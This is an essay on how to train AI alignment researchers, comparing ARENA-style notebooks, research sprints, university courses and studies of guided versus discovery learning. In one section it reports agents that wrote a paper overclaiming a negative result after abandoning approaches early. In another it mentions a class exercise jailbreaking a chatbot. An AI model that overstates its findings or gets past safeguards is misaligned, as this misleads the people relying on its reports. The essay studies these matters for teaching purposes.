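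Students then spend two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each, which they should be prepared to throw away. A student who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it's fine to pick another problem. Nanda says he often spends more than half of a project working out what is going on, so beginners shouldn't worry about lacking a plan. At the end of each project, students should spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried and what they would do differently.

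Projects then gradually grow into one- or two-week sprints. At the end of each sprint, the student decides whether to continue, and Nanda's default is to move on unless the project seems truly promising.

Shlegeris designed MLAB's small coding tasks around fast feedback, and Nanda uses the same principle to argue for early research, telling students to start with the skills that give the quickest feedback. Students can often tell within minutes whether an experiment ran properly and what it seems to show, but may need months to find out whether the question was worth asking. A series of tiny projects lets them practise running and interpreting experiments many times before they have to rely on their own choice of question.

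Nanda's advice supports the sprint proposal less than TheManxLoiner suggests. His students stay in one field, so what they learn in one project helps with the next, whereas the proposal changes field every week. They also do several smaller projects before attempting a one-week sprint. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, partly because experiments give quick results without much computing power. Experiments in the proposal's third week may not give results as quickly, since a model can take hours to train.

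The advice is also fairly compatible with ARENA. A month is about as long as the taught part of the course, though ARENA devotes only one of those weeks to interpretability. Someone who went straight from ARENA to a two-day project would be more or less following Nanda's plan, but he would object if they went back to do the notebooks they had missed.

Nanda calls his guide "deliberately highly opinionated", and it draws mainly on his experience as a researcher and mentor. He reports that people new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months of joining his group at MATS. However, they had to apply to join, and they have weekly check-ins with an experienced researcher. Their success is decent evidence that beginners can start research early with a good mentor, but not that they can do it alone.

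### If agents write the code

The ARENA graduate also made an argument that has become more important as coding agents have improved. The graduate saw the hard parts of research as asking the right questions, designing good experiments, developing taste and, only "to some extent", writing code. ARENA mainly teaches coding, which is also the part that agents are most likely to take over. Practice in writing code therefore loses value, judgment becomes the scarce skill, and students should spend their time on problems that require judgment.

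Some evidence supports the first step. Nanda noticed that MATS scholars were strikingly better than those of half a year earlier, and attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. McDougall answers that people still have to catch agents' mistakes. That gives students a reason to understand code, but not necessarily to write much of it by hand.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two research questions. Both came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. For each question, the researchers gave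 Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and access to GPUs and the web. It ran in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and manage other agents. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, for example, the agent traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. The researchers intervened only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

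This supports the claim that code is becoming easy to produce, but it also weakens part of the sprint proposal. Week Zero would teach people to set up infrastructure and manage GPUs, and the agents did both on their own. If agents' competence is a reason to drop coding exercises, it is also a reason to shorten Week Zero.

The research was much worse. The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when its first test gave some positive results. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data. It had about 110 hours left, but wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

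The failures suggest that "judgment" is too broad a name for the scarce skill. Both graders found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, so the agents could propose reasonable things to try. They could also find flaws. Kirgis and colleagues had each agent send its drafts to a reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human graders later made. But it listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents were bad at recognising when a test had been too weak to rule out an idea, and at abandoning a whole approach while they still had time.

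A rerun of the second project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software had similar results. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset that had changed over time. However, it spent most of its $3,000 before it began testing a candidate solution at a larger scale, and ran out of money with nearly 100 hours left.

### What two projects can establish

Two successes are enough to show that an agent can do the engineering for a demanding project, but two failures are weaker evidence that agents can't do open-ended research, because another question or a better set-up might have gone differently. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had themselves spent months answering the same questions. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result when they had nothing better. The researchers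 acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

These problems probably don't explain such low scores. The graders mainly complained about badly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The model's failings are harder to separate from those of the software around it. One reader of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two of the researchers, argued that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the whole system. The Codex run makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failings, but that run covered only one question.

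Agents do better when judged by a lower standard. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, reports that they can readily produce papers good enough for a workshop, a conference's smaller and less selective side event. In his own experiments, an agent given a few starting papers and a general outline of the research process could write a plausible submission after a few hours on a GPU machine. This is consistent with two rejections by a stricter standard, but it suggests that agents can already handle some modest research projects, and a student's first sprint would probably be about as modest.

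The study by Kirgis and colleagues is hard to apply to teaching because no students took part. A beginner given the same six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection, so the results don't show that beginners have better judgment than agents. They also don't show whether a person working with an agent would have rescued either project, or what training would have helped them do so. The researchers plan to test more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents do much better, judgment may stop being scarce, and the argument for focusing on it will weaken, as the argument for coding exercises already has.

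Even if judgment stays scarce, it may not be the best thing to practise first. Nanda tells beginners to mostly ignore research taste at first, because it develops slowly and is much easier to learn from a mentor. He also warns that novices often become confident in their ideas before they can recognise the bad ones. He suggests that until their taste improves, they can take a question from a mentor or make a small extension to an existing paper.

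## How university courses combine guided exercises with open questions

ARENA has 20 days of teaching before the capstones begin, counting the optional first week. At six to seven hours a day, participants can spend 120 to 140 hours on guided exercises, working in pairs with teaching assistants on call. University instructors who want to combine guided exercises with open-ended problems have far less class time.

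Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* lists two 80-minute classes a week, and the 19 classes in spring 2026 total about 25 hours. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a broader course on AI safety, had 13 weekly sessions of two and three-quarter hours, about 36 hours in total, mostly filled by lectures and discussion. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) combines a two-hour lecture with a two-hour exercise class on Mondays from April to July, for a total of at most 58 hours.

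Homework narrows the gap. In Harvard's official course evaluation (2025), 32 students reported working an average of 5.5 hours a week outside class, which adds about 70 hours over 13 weeks and brings the total to a little over 100. A European credit normally stands for 25 to 30 hours of work, so Tübingen's six credits amount to 150 to 180 hours, more than ARENA's four taught weeks.

But students spend a lot of this time reading. One Harvard student estimated one or two hours of work in most weeks, plus a total of 10 to 15 hours on projects and experiments. Those 10 to 15 hours equal about two days at ARENA. Students also do their homework between other courses, with nobody nearby to explain an error message. So they mainly lack long stretches of supervised coding.

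Courses save some time by requiring in advance much of what ARENA teaches in its first week. Harvard's students, for example, already had to be able to train a basic neural network. Courses still have to cut topics or exercises. Stanford's course keeps the guided exercises but teaches only interpretability, which is part of one of ARENA's four taught weeks. Harvard's course ranged from jailbreaks to economics and military uses of AI, and had no regular exercises. Boaz Barak, who taught it, wrote partway through the term in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that weekly homework was hard to fit into a course like this. He also worried that students weren't getting enough hands-on experience.

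### ARENA in two weeks, or on Saturdays

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) has shortened ARENA itself. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) invited applications for the first ARBOx, in January 2025, which concentrated on transformers and interpretability and added a short introduction to reinforcement learning. The second run, according to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025), lasted from 30 June to 11 July 2025. TheManxLoiner, who has been a teaching assistant at ARBOx, recalled its timetable in the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*:

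| Day | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolutional networks, a design often used for images | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Transformers | Reinforcement learning |
| 3 | The induction circuit, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence | Project |
| 4 | The circuit GPT-2 uses to choose the right name | Project |
| 5 | Another interpretability notebook, probably on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features | Project |

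The shorter course has seven days of notebooks, or 42 to 49 hours, about a third of what ARENA offers. It leaves out the evaluations week and most of the fundamentals. But participants spent three of its ten days on projects, compared with five of 25 at ARENA, so a larger share of the time went to open-ended work. TheManxLoiner recommends it over ARENA for that efficiency, and missed only one exercise from the rest of the curriculum, on how a piece of research would make AI safer.

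For the fourth run, from 28 June to 10 July 2026, OAISI (2026) planned lectures in the morning and pair programming in the afternoon. Participants would still build GPT-2 small and finish with a small project, but the syllabus now also included steering and the replication of recent alignment research such as emergent misalignment. Replication was therefore part of the taught material as well as a possible project.

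An Australian programme, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), spread the notebooks over 14 Saturdays, from 1 March to 31 May 2025, for people who couldn't leave their jobs or degrees. Its 21 participants met in Sydney and Melbourne from 9:30 to 5:00, starting with an hour's lecture. They programmed with a different partner each week, and one teaching assistant supported both cities remotely.

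The organisers covered about one ARENA day each Saturday:

- Weeks 1–3: foundations, including neural networks and optimisation
- Weeks 4–8: transformers and interpretability
- Weeks 9–11: evaluations
- Weeks 12–14: projects

At this rate, all of ARENA would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA dropped the reinforcement learning chapter, though several people there asked for it. ARBOx had instead kept reinforcement learning and dropped evaluations.

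Participants also studied for about three and a half hours between Saturdays, so they spent almost 11 hours, including breaks, on each day of ARENA's material. Some of the extra time probably went on remembering what they had done a week earlier, although they may also have finished more of the exercises than people at ARENA do.

TARA cost 18,880 Australian dollars, or about 900 per participant. Each additional participant would have cost only about 380, as long as one teaching assistant could handle the group. These figures depend on free venues and on volunteers who did much of the organising. Participants paid a deposit of 150 dollars and got 165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and finished a project. For future runs, the organisers suggested cutting the least useful exercises and writing some project proposals in advance, which would make the last three weeks slightly less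 open. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a Finnish bootcamp, advised by ARENA staff, where participants studied remotely and then met in person for a week of project work.

None of these programmes awards university credit, and there seems to be no public record of a for-credit course that assigns ARENA's notebooks. The Copenhagen exercise on repeated tokens comes closest, but its instructors only took inspiration from ARENA. University staff tend to write their own exercises. For their graduate course at Tel Aviv University, *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Geva and Gottesman (2025) published a Colab exercise and a separate solution for each of the first five weeks. Length may be one reason, since an ARENA notebook that takes a full day would fill two or three weeks of ordinary classes, and an instructor who cuts it to fit has to rewrite much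 of it anyway.

### Replicating a result, then changing it

Before admitting students to Harvard's AI safety course, the staff asked them to reproduce a variant of the emergent misalignment experiment with supplied code and instructions. Barak announced this assignment, Homework Zero, in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. It was due on 4 August 2025, a month before the first class, and applicants could claim up to $40 for computing. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form. The staff chose about 70 based on their homework, interest and background. Roughly half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students.

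For the midterm, groups replicated one of five papers suggested by the staff and added a small open-ended extension, such as trying different prompts or checking whether the result held for another model or dataset. Each group had about $50 to spend. For example, a group might choose a paper showing that a certain prompt makes a model admit its mistakes more often. If the students first reproduce the published effect and then find nothing in a second model, they have some reason to think that the models differ. If they tested only the second model, they couldn't rule out a bug in their own code. Starting from a published paper also lets students ask a real question without having to invent every part of the experiment.

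Rinberg thinks this kind of work is also useful to the field. He says that many AI safety papers amount to trying something and finding that it worked, and that academics could find out when such results fail to hold. A student's twist does this on a small scale. It's also more likely to produce something worth knowing than a beginner's attempt at an entirely new method, because a failure to extend a well-known result can be informative.

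For the final project, groups could extend the midterm format, as one did to study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Or they could pursue a more open question, explain why the answer would matter, review the literature and design an evaluation. Two groups tried to identify which language model they were talking to using as few questions as possible. Another studied AI psychosis, in which conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a user's delusions. A project listed on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) investigated how a model trained on another's output can pick up the other model's hidden traits, such as a liking for owls, even when that output is lists of numbers.

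Most students worked in groups of two to four, and they produced about 23 projects. Each project had a budget of up to $500, for a maximum of about $11,500 in total, but Rinberg says most groups spent much less. Staff time was probably the tighter limit. The course had one professor and four teaching assistants, but most groups went to Rinberg because he knew the most about AI safety. Although he kept meetings to 30 minutes, one round with 23 groups would take more than 11 hours, not counting time spent reading drafts.

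Rinberg also compiled a long list of project ideas from other researchers, but only about five groups chose a project from it. He wasn't sure the list had been worth the effort, but would probably make it again because he suspected that other students had used it as a model for their own proposals. Making such a list is a sensible use of staff time if it helps students see how narrow a feasible question is, though the number of projects taken from it doesn't measure that.

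The students had little time to pursue their questions. Staff assigned the final project in early November, and about two weeks later each group met a teaching assistant and wrote a one-page proposal. The papers were due on 3 December, so a group that changed direction after its meeting had about two weeks left, which included Thanksgiving.

Students could get more practice by volunteering, in groups of about four, to run an experiment for one of the weekly lectures and present the results in 15 minutes. For the lecture on training, the suggested experiment was to begin a prompt with "You are" and a famous person's name, and to use reinforcement learning to find which of 10,000 names improved the model's performance. Barak was pleased with the presentations, including those about failed approaches, since researchers seldom hear about other people's failures. But the experiments earned no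 credit, and Rinberg thought the groups needed clearer guidance. He suggested letting the experiments count as extra credit or replace the midterm.

### What Harvard's students wanted more of

Students rated the course highly. In Harvard's evaluation, 35 of the 65 enrolled students gave it a mean overall score of 4.43 out of 5, and the assignments scored 4.19. In written comments, students repeatedly made two requests that were in tension with each other.

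Some students wanted more time for open-ended work. They asked for the final project to start earlier and for the staff to settle the instructions and grading criteria sooner. One student had already committed to a team project in another course because the projects weren't on the original syllabus. Others wanted more guided technical practice, such as problem sets, extra mini-projects or more technical lectures. One had enjoyed Homework Zero and was surprised that the class was mostly reading.

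These requests would compete in a full timetable, but this course apparently had room for both. Of the 32 students who rated its difficulty, ten called it easy or very easy and none called it very difficult. Giving feedback on the extra work would be the bigger problem. Feedback already scored lowest among the evaluation's general questions about the course, at 3.59, slightly below the department's average. A few students had received detailed comments, while others said they had got hardly any. Eight more problem sets would make this worse unless the exercises came with automated tests or the course hired more staff.

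Even people who were selected partly for completing a replication asked for more exercises. ARENA's defenders could cite this as a sign that project work alone leaves gaps that students notice. But the comments come from a few people at one university, and nobody tested whether problem sets would have improved their projects.

Rinberg doubts that the course would have gone as well if it had been an ordinary undergraduate class. The staff sometimes had to set assignments before the rubrics were ready and relied on students to work out roughly what was expected and not to worry much about grades. First-year students given the same instructions might have needed a clearer definition of what counted as a sufficiently open twist.

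### Teaching the methods first

Stanford's instructors taught the methods before students began replicating papers. The course ran from 30 March to 3 June 2026. In the first five weeks, students worked through interactive notebooks during the lectures, and Stanford's published schedule lists one for seven of the ten classes. Topics included probes, steering and causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular part of a model.

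The seven Stanford classes total just over nine hours, so their notebooks must contain far less than ARENA's. But the notebook for the 27 April class covers how to design counterfactuals, which are altered inputs like the second version of the sentence about Mary and John. In ARENA's exercise on GPT-2, students don't have to decide how to design these inputs.

Guest researchers gave most of the remaining lectures while students worked on their projects. Each group of two or three chose a published paper, reproduced one of its key figures, and wrote an explanation that a classmate could follow. The project made up most of the grade. The staff didn't want students to reproduce whole papers, because researchers usually publish code that already does this. *Final project*, the brief for students, recommends some short tutorials built on nnsight as examples, including one on a paper about how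 models represent truth. Any of these would have earned full credit.

Stanford students choose a paper and decide how to explain it, but they can finish the course without asking a question of their own. Explaining a paper is a modest goal, though probably a realistic one for a ten-week term. To explain each step of someone else's analysis, students have to understand why the researchers took it, and they can discover that they don't. But they get little practice at deciding what to test next.

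The course needed a lot of staff even without original research. Stanford lists four instructors, two teaching assistants and a course manager. Each group also had a mentor, either a PhD researcher or someone working in industry. More than 200 people applied. The staff added places but then stopped, citing a shortage of staff, mentors and computing power.

Saarland University's *Implementing Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2025) also starts with methods but leaves much more time for students' own projects. Between October and December, the class spent one 90-minute session on each of six methods, including probing, sparse autoencoders and activation patching (replacing activations from one run with those from another). Each session had a short lecture and a hands-on part, followed by a small homework assignment. Students then worked on their own projects from 5 January until the code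 and report were due on 31 March. They could attend office hours most weeks, and they presented their progress in February and results in March.

Those six sessions total nine hours, almost the same as Stanford's notebook classes, but the project lasted 12 weeks. The university gives master's students eight credits and bachelor's students 12, which implies at least 200 and 300 hours of work respectively. The instructor warns that the workload is similar to that of a bachelor's thesis, and that doing the project half-heartedly is no fun. Some students from earlier years have published their work, so the format can lead to publications, but those students were probably among the most motivated, and most others may not achieve the same.

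*Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025), a course at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, allows only one week for lectures and student presentations of papers. From the second week, groups do independent projects with existing software libraries. Students can get results quickly this way, but they may overlook what a ready-made method, such as path patching, holds fixed.

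### Starting with the students' question

In Neural Mechanics, a 2026 course at Northeastern University, students began looking for a research question before they had learned the methods. They studied how language models represent concepts from fields outside computer science. Each team had a PhD student from one of those fields, one or more graduate students in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from David Bau's interpretability lab. In the introductory week, students formed teams and thought of two or three candidate concepts. They pitched a project on 15 January, two days after the first class on methods.

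From then on, Tuesdays were for methods and Thursdays mostly for project updates. A selection of weeks shows how closely the two were linked:

| Week | Tuesday's class | What teams were due to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The logit lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction at each layer | A project pitch |
| 2 | Steering | First plots, using the logit lens or a similar tool |
| 3 | Building datasets and measuring behaviour | Benchmark results and a choice of model |
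| 5 | Finding where a model computes something | Causal experiments |
| 6 | Probes and their pitfalls | A trained probe for the team's concept |
| 8 | Circuits | Refined hypotheses and repeated experiments |
| 11 | Writing a paper | A draft introduction and methods section for peer review |

Suppose a law student's team wanted to know how a model represents negligence. In the third week, the team would have to write examples of negligent and careful behaviour and make sure the negligent ones weren't simply longer or more violent. Three weeks later, the team could train a probe on those examples. If the probe worked suspiciously well, the students would have to ask whether they had made the dataset too easy.

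Notebooks play a smaller part here than at Stanford. The schedule links to Colab notebooks only in the first, fifth and tenth weeks. For much of the term, students practise each method on their own project instead of a prepared exercise.

This resembles the just-in-time learning that the former ARENA participant recommended, except that the instructors fix the order of the methods. The students choose the concept and gather the data. They don't have to guess which techniques exist, but a team that needs causal experiments in the second week has to wait or work ahead with its mentor.

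The harder problem is that students choose their question when they know least about the field. Nanda's beginners can discard their first projects, but a Northeastern team has to turn its early idea into a full paper by 22 April. A mentor can help the team avoid a hopeless question in January. Students can also refine their hypotheses later, but after weeks of building a dataset they'll be reluctant to start again.

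The teams aimed to submit papers to major machine learning conferences and needed close supervision to have a chance. The instructors had to provide a mentor for each team and hold an update session almost every week. In a 100-minute class, ten teams would get ten minutes each. Northeastern could offer this because an active lab had mentors available and an interest in the resulting papers. Few departments could copy this arrangement immediately. The university also invited students to join a study of what they learned from the course.

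UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) ran guided work alongside a project but kept the two largely separate. Students formed project teams in the first two weeks, submitted a two-page proposal on 30 October and presented their results on 8 December. Meanwhile, they completed eight weekly homework assignments in groups of four. In one class session, they also implemented an attack that makes small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and in another they tried to jailbreak TritonGPT.

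Homework counted for 40% of the grade, and the project and the closed-book quiz at the end counted for 25% each. A student who divided their time according to these weights would spend more of it on homework than on the project. The instructor partly corrected for this by setting no new homework in the ninth week so that teams could concentrate on their research.

A professor and two teaching assistants taught the course, with free access to Tinker, Thinking Machines' tool for fine-tuning models. This is a far smaller commitment than providing a mentor for every team. Students may have to work toward Saturday's deadline on a topic unrelated to their project, but those whose project fails still finish the term having practised eight topics.

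### What each order asks of students and staff

| Order | Examples | Main demand on students | Main demand on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, then open | Saarland, ARBOx, TARA | Keep enough time and energy for the project | Write the exercises first, then supervise every project at once |
| Both in parallel | Northeastern, UC San Diego | Choose a question early and manage two kinds of work | Teach and supervise throughout the term |
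| Replication with an extension | Harvard | Get someone else's result to work, then find one worthwhile change | Choose suitable papers and judge different extensions |

Stanford follows the first order but stops at replication. In this order, if a difficult notebook takes an extra week, the project loses that time because the date of the final presentations is fixed. Saarland guards against this by giving the project more weeks than the methods. An instructor with only ten weeks could protect the project by having students submit a question by the middle of term, even if they can't start work on it yet.

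Running the exercises and the project in parallel gives students more time to recover from a bad question, as long as someone tells them it is bad. Weekly updates in front of the class are useful for this, because other teams can learn from the criticism. Without regular supervision, a team that starts early may just spend longer on the wrong experiment. The instructor should also decide whether the homework should help with the project. If so, students have to know their topic before the instructor can finish writing the exercises, unless the exercises are general enough for each team to use its own data.

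Replication with an extension needs the least supervision of the three while students are reproducing the original result, since they can compare their output with the published figure. Staff have to do more beforehand, because they must check that a group can reproduce each paper within a few weeks and with $50 of computing. Otherwise, the students will never reach the extension. Staff can reuse the papers the next year, but if earlier students have published their code, the replication will be easier and more of the challenge will have to come from the extension.

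The courses' results are harder to compare than these differences because the courses admitted different students, lasted for different lengths of time and aimed at different final products. Harvard's good evaluation therefore doesn't mean that its order was better than Saarland's.

Instructors could learn more from reruns, because the same staff would be changing one course. Stanford says it will probably teach its course again in spring 2027. Harvard doesn't appear to have announced a run for autumn 2026, so Rinberg's recommendations have not been tried there. He would keep the current assignments but release the rubrics sooner and start the final projects earlier. If the final project started early enough to overlap with the midterm, Harvard's course would become more like Northeastern's, and its teaching assistants would have to supervise open questions for much more of the term.

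## Whether guided practice carries over to open problems

Education researchers can compare teaching methods more fairly than the university courses allow, by teaching similar groups the same material in different ways and giving them the same test. Some of their studies measure transfer, which means applying what was learned on one kind of task to a different kind. The ARENA graduate who went on to MATS doubted that notebook practice had transferred to research. No controlled study seems to have compared alignment notebooks with research sprints, so the closest evidence comes from studies of programming, mathematics and physics lessons.

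Researchers often report results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A version called g corrects for small samples. If d is 0.2, the average student in the higher-scoring group outscores about 58% of the other group. If d is 0.5, that student outscores about 69%.

### Why beginners learn from finished solutions

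People use working memory to hold and combine information while they think, and it can handle only a few unfamiliar items at a time. A student who implements path patching for the first time has to remember the shapes of several arrays, the syntax of a new library, and which activations came from which run. If the student also has to search for the solution, they may have no capacity left to notice why the method works. An experienced researcher has the same limit but knows the procedure as one familiar pattern, which psychologists call a schema, so it takes up much less working memory.

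This account, known as cognitive load theory, predicts the worked-example effect, in which beginners who study problems with complete solutions tend to do better on similar problems afterwards than beginners who spend the time solving problems themselves. ARENA's reference solutions can serve as worked examples, though probably not for a student who opens one just to copy a missing line.

In a completion exercise, the student gets part of a working program and supplies the rest, much as in an ARENA notebook. Van Merriënboer (1990), in *Strategies for Programming Instruction in High School*, compared this format with writing whole programs. Volunteers from grades 10 to 12 took ten lessons in COMAL-80, a simple programming language. One group of 28 modified and extended existing programs, while a matched group of 29 designed and wrote new ones. Afterwards, the completion group was better at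 constructing programs, and fewer of its members had dropped out.

But the completion group was no better at interpreting programs. Van Merriënboer concluded that its members had learned to use templates (standard patterns such as a loop that adds up a list) without necessarily understanding how they worked.

Van Merriënboer and de Croock (1992), in *Strategies for computer-based programming instruction*, found a similar advantage among 40 undergraduates who were new to programming. The students spent two and a half hours learning to write programs that draw pictures. Those who completed partly written programs used templates better than those who wrote programs from scratch, both in a program-writing test and in a multiple-choice test on the language. Students writing from scratch often had to stop and search for a useful example, while the completion group already had one in front of them.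 The researchers suggested that completion exercises also make students study the code, because they can't fill a gap in a program they haven't read carefully.

Both experiments support using function stubs to teach beginners to write code. The 1990 result also partly supports critics of notebooks, because a researcher who uses coding agents needs to interpret programs at least as much as write them. Neither experiment included open-ended research, since even the students who wrote whole programs had an assigned task.

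### The dispute over minimal guidance

In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued that discovery learning, problem-based learning and inquiry learning overload beginners' working memory by leaving them to search for things a teacher could have explained. They also argued that practising a profession is different from learning to practise it, so beginners shouldn't necessarily learn science by doing what scientists do. On this view, a newcomer to alignment shouldn't start with a research sprint just because researchers work that way.

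Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) replied that problem-based and inquiry learning shouldn't be classed as minimally guided, because good versions of both include a lot of guidance. Teachers break up the task, ask students to explain their reasoning, and give short lessons when students need them. Hmelo-Silver and her colleagues also criticised the usual tests because they don't measure some of what these methods aim to teach, such as directing one's own learning.

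*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) covered the two kinds of discovery in separate meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The first used 108 studies to compare explicit instruction with unassisted discovery, in which learners had to find a rule or idea without guidance. The second covered 56 studies of enhanced discovery, in which learners had help such as regular feedback or prompts to explain their thinking. The table shows the main results. A negative number means that the discovery group learned less than the comparison group.

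| Kind of discovery | Comparison | d |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, overall | Explicit instruction | −0.38 |
| Unassisted | Worked examples | −0.63 |
| Unassisted | Feedback | −0.46 |
| Unassisted | Direct teaching | −0.29 |
| Enhanced, overall | Other instruction | 0.30 |
| Guided step by step or with regular feedback | Other instruction | 0.50 |
| With prompts to explain | Other instruction | 0.36 |
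| Generating one's own rules or answers | Other instruction | −0.15 |

Kirschner's side was therefore right about unassisted discovery, and Hmelo-Silver's side was right that guidance changes the result. But enhanced discovery did only about as well as worked examples alone (d = 0.06).

The effects also varied with age and subject. Unassisted discovery put adults at a smaller disadvantage than adolescents (−0.26 against −0.53), and adults gained more from enhanced discovery than children did. The disadvantage of unassisted discovery was significantly smaller in computer skills than in science or problem solving. These results are encouraging for adult programmers who want to experiment, but even adults learned less without guidance.

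The averages hide a lot of variation, because the studies ranged from children's arithmetic to motor skills. Publication bias may also have distorted them, since explicit instruction had a clear advantage over unassisted discovery in studies from leading journals (−0.67) but almost none in unpublished work (−0.01).

By these definitions, an ARENA notebook with tests and hints is guided discovery, and so is a sprint with an attentive mentor. The poor results for unassisted discovery are mainly evidence against leaving beginners alone with an open problem. Neither Nanda nor TheManxLoiner proposes this as the main way to learn, although Nanda expects some people to start without a mentor.

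Alfieri and colleagues describe David Klahr's case for directly teaching children to change one variable at a time, which applies particularly to experimental work. Children who change two things at once still get a result, and nothing in the apparatus shows them their mistake. In a 2004 experiment by Klahr and Nigam with 52 children in each group, the discovery group did much worse than the group given explicit instruction (d = −1.14).

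An alignment student who changes both the names and the grammar in a path patching experiment can't tell which change affected the result. The code will still run and produce a graph, so the student may need a teacher to point out the problem.

### Attempting the problem first

In productive failure, students attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it. They usually fail or find a partial solution, and then have a lesson that compares their attempts with the standard method. Before a class on probes, for example, students could receive activations from true and false sentences and spend half an hour looking for a way to tell them apart. Even if nothing worked, they would understand the problem better by the time they learned to subtract one group's average activation from the other's.

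*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies of whether students should attempt problems before or after instruction. Students who attempted the problems first learned more (g = 0.36). The effect was generally larger, up to 0.58, when teachers followed the principles of productive failure closely.

In the meta-analysis by Alfieri and colleagues, students who had to invent their own strategies or experiments did worse than those who had explicit instruction (d = −0.34). Productive failure probably avoids this problem because a lesson follows the attempt. Students only need to learn enough about the problem to appreciate the right method when they see it, not discover it themselves. Both groups in the productive failure studies get instruction, so the result gives no reason to leave it out.

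The benefit also depends on what students are learning. Sinha says in Tech & Learning's *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education* that instruction first works just as well for learning to compute a standard deviation, but attempting the problem first seems to work much better for understanding the steps or applying the idea to a different problem. By analogy, an instructor could just explain how to log an experiment, but might let students struggle for a while with how to measure a model's honesty.

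But Sinha and Kapur found that instruction first worked better for children in grades two to five, and for domain-general skills, which people can use in many subjects. Designing a fair comparison is arguably one of these skills. If so, advocates of early research can't assume that the overall result applies to research judgment, even though productive failure sounds like research.

*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), an article from ETH Zurich, describes a university course in which students could try extra problems before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% did. The historical pass rate was 55%, and the article reports a success rate 20 percent higher for students who did the problems. But these students had volunteered for extra work and may have been more likely to pass anyway, so the course is better evidence that undergraduates will accept the method than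 that it works well.

### When help gets in the way

Worked examples become less useful as students learn more, and can eventually hinder learning. This is called the expertise reversal effect. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of an early paper on the subject, explains that experts still have to process guidance they don't need. An explanation that gives a novice a schema may draw an expert's attention away from the schema they already have.

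A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues supports both halves of this claim. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, it covered 60 studies and 176 effect sizes, with almost 6,000 participants. Extra assistance improved learning by about half a standard deviation for people with little prior knowledge and reduced it by slightly less than that for people with more.

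Expertise here means knowledge of the topic, so an experienced programmer isn't necessarily an expert. An engineer with ten years of Python may find an explanation of type annotations tedious and still need every hint in the path patching exercises. In a group as mixed as ARENA's, the same notebook will give some people too much help and others too little. Optional hints solve part of this problem, but a stub still fixes the function's inputs and outputs for everyone.

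The effect is also a reason for instructors to withdraw help as students improve. By the fourth time a student extracts activations from a model, they should probably write the function without a stub. The meta-analysis doesn't establish exactly when to make the change, and most alignment courses have no test to show when a student is ready.

### Physics labs that confirm results, and labs that leave decisions to students

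Physics laboratories are the closest well-studied analogue to research training. In a traditional introductory lab, students follow instructions to confirm a result they already know from a lecture. Holmes, Olsen and colleagues (2017), in *Value added or misattributed?*, tested whether such labs help students learn the physics. They studied nine courses at three American universities in which the lab was optional.

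Students who chose the lab tended to be stronger, so the researchers couldn't simply compare exam scores. They calculated how much better each student did on lab-related exam questions than on other questions, then compared this difference between students who had taken the lab and those who hadn't. The lab's average benefit was 0.24 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.67, and the researchers found no significant benefit on conceptual questions either. Physics Today's *Introductory physics labs* explains that Holmes and Wieman had hoped for a boost of about 30% on the related questions, which had seemed reasonable because labs took up about 30% of teaching time in the courses they first examined.

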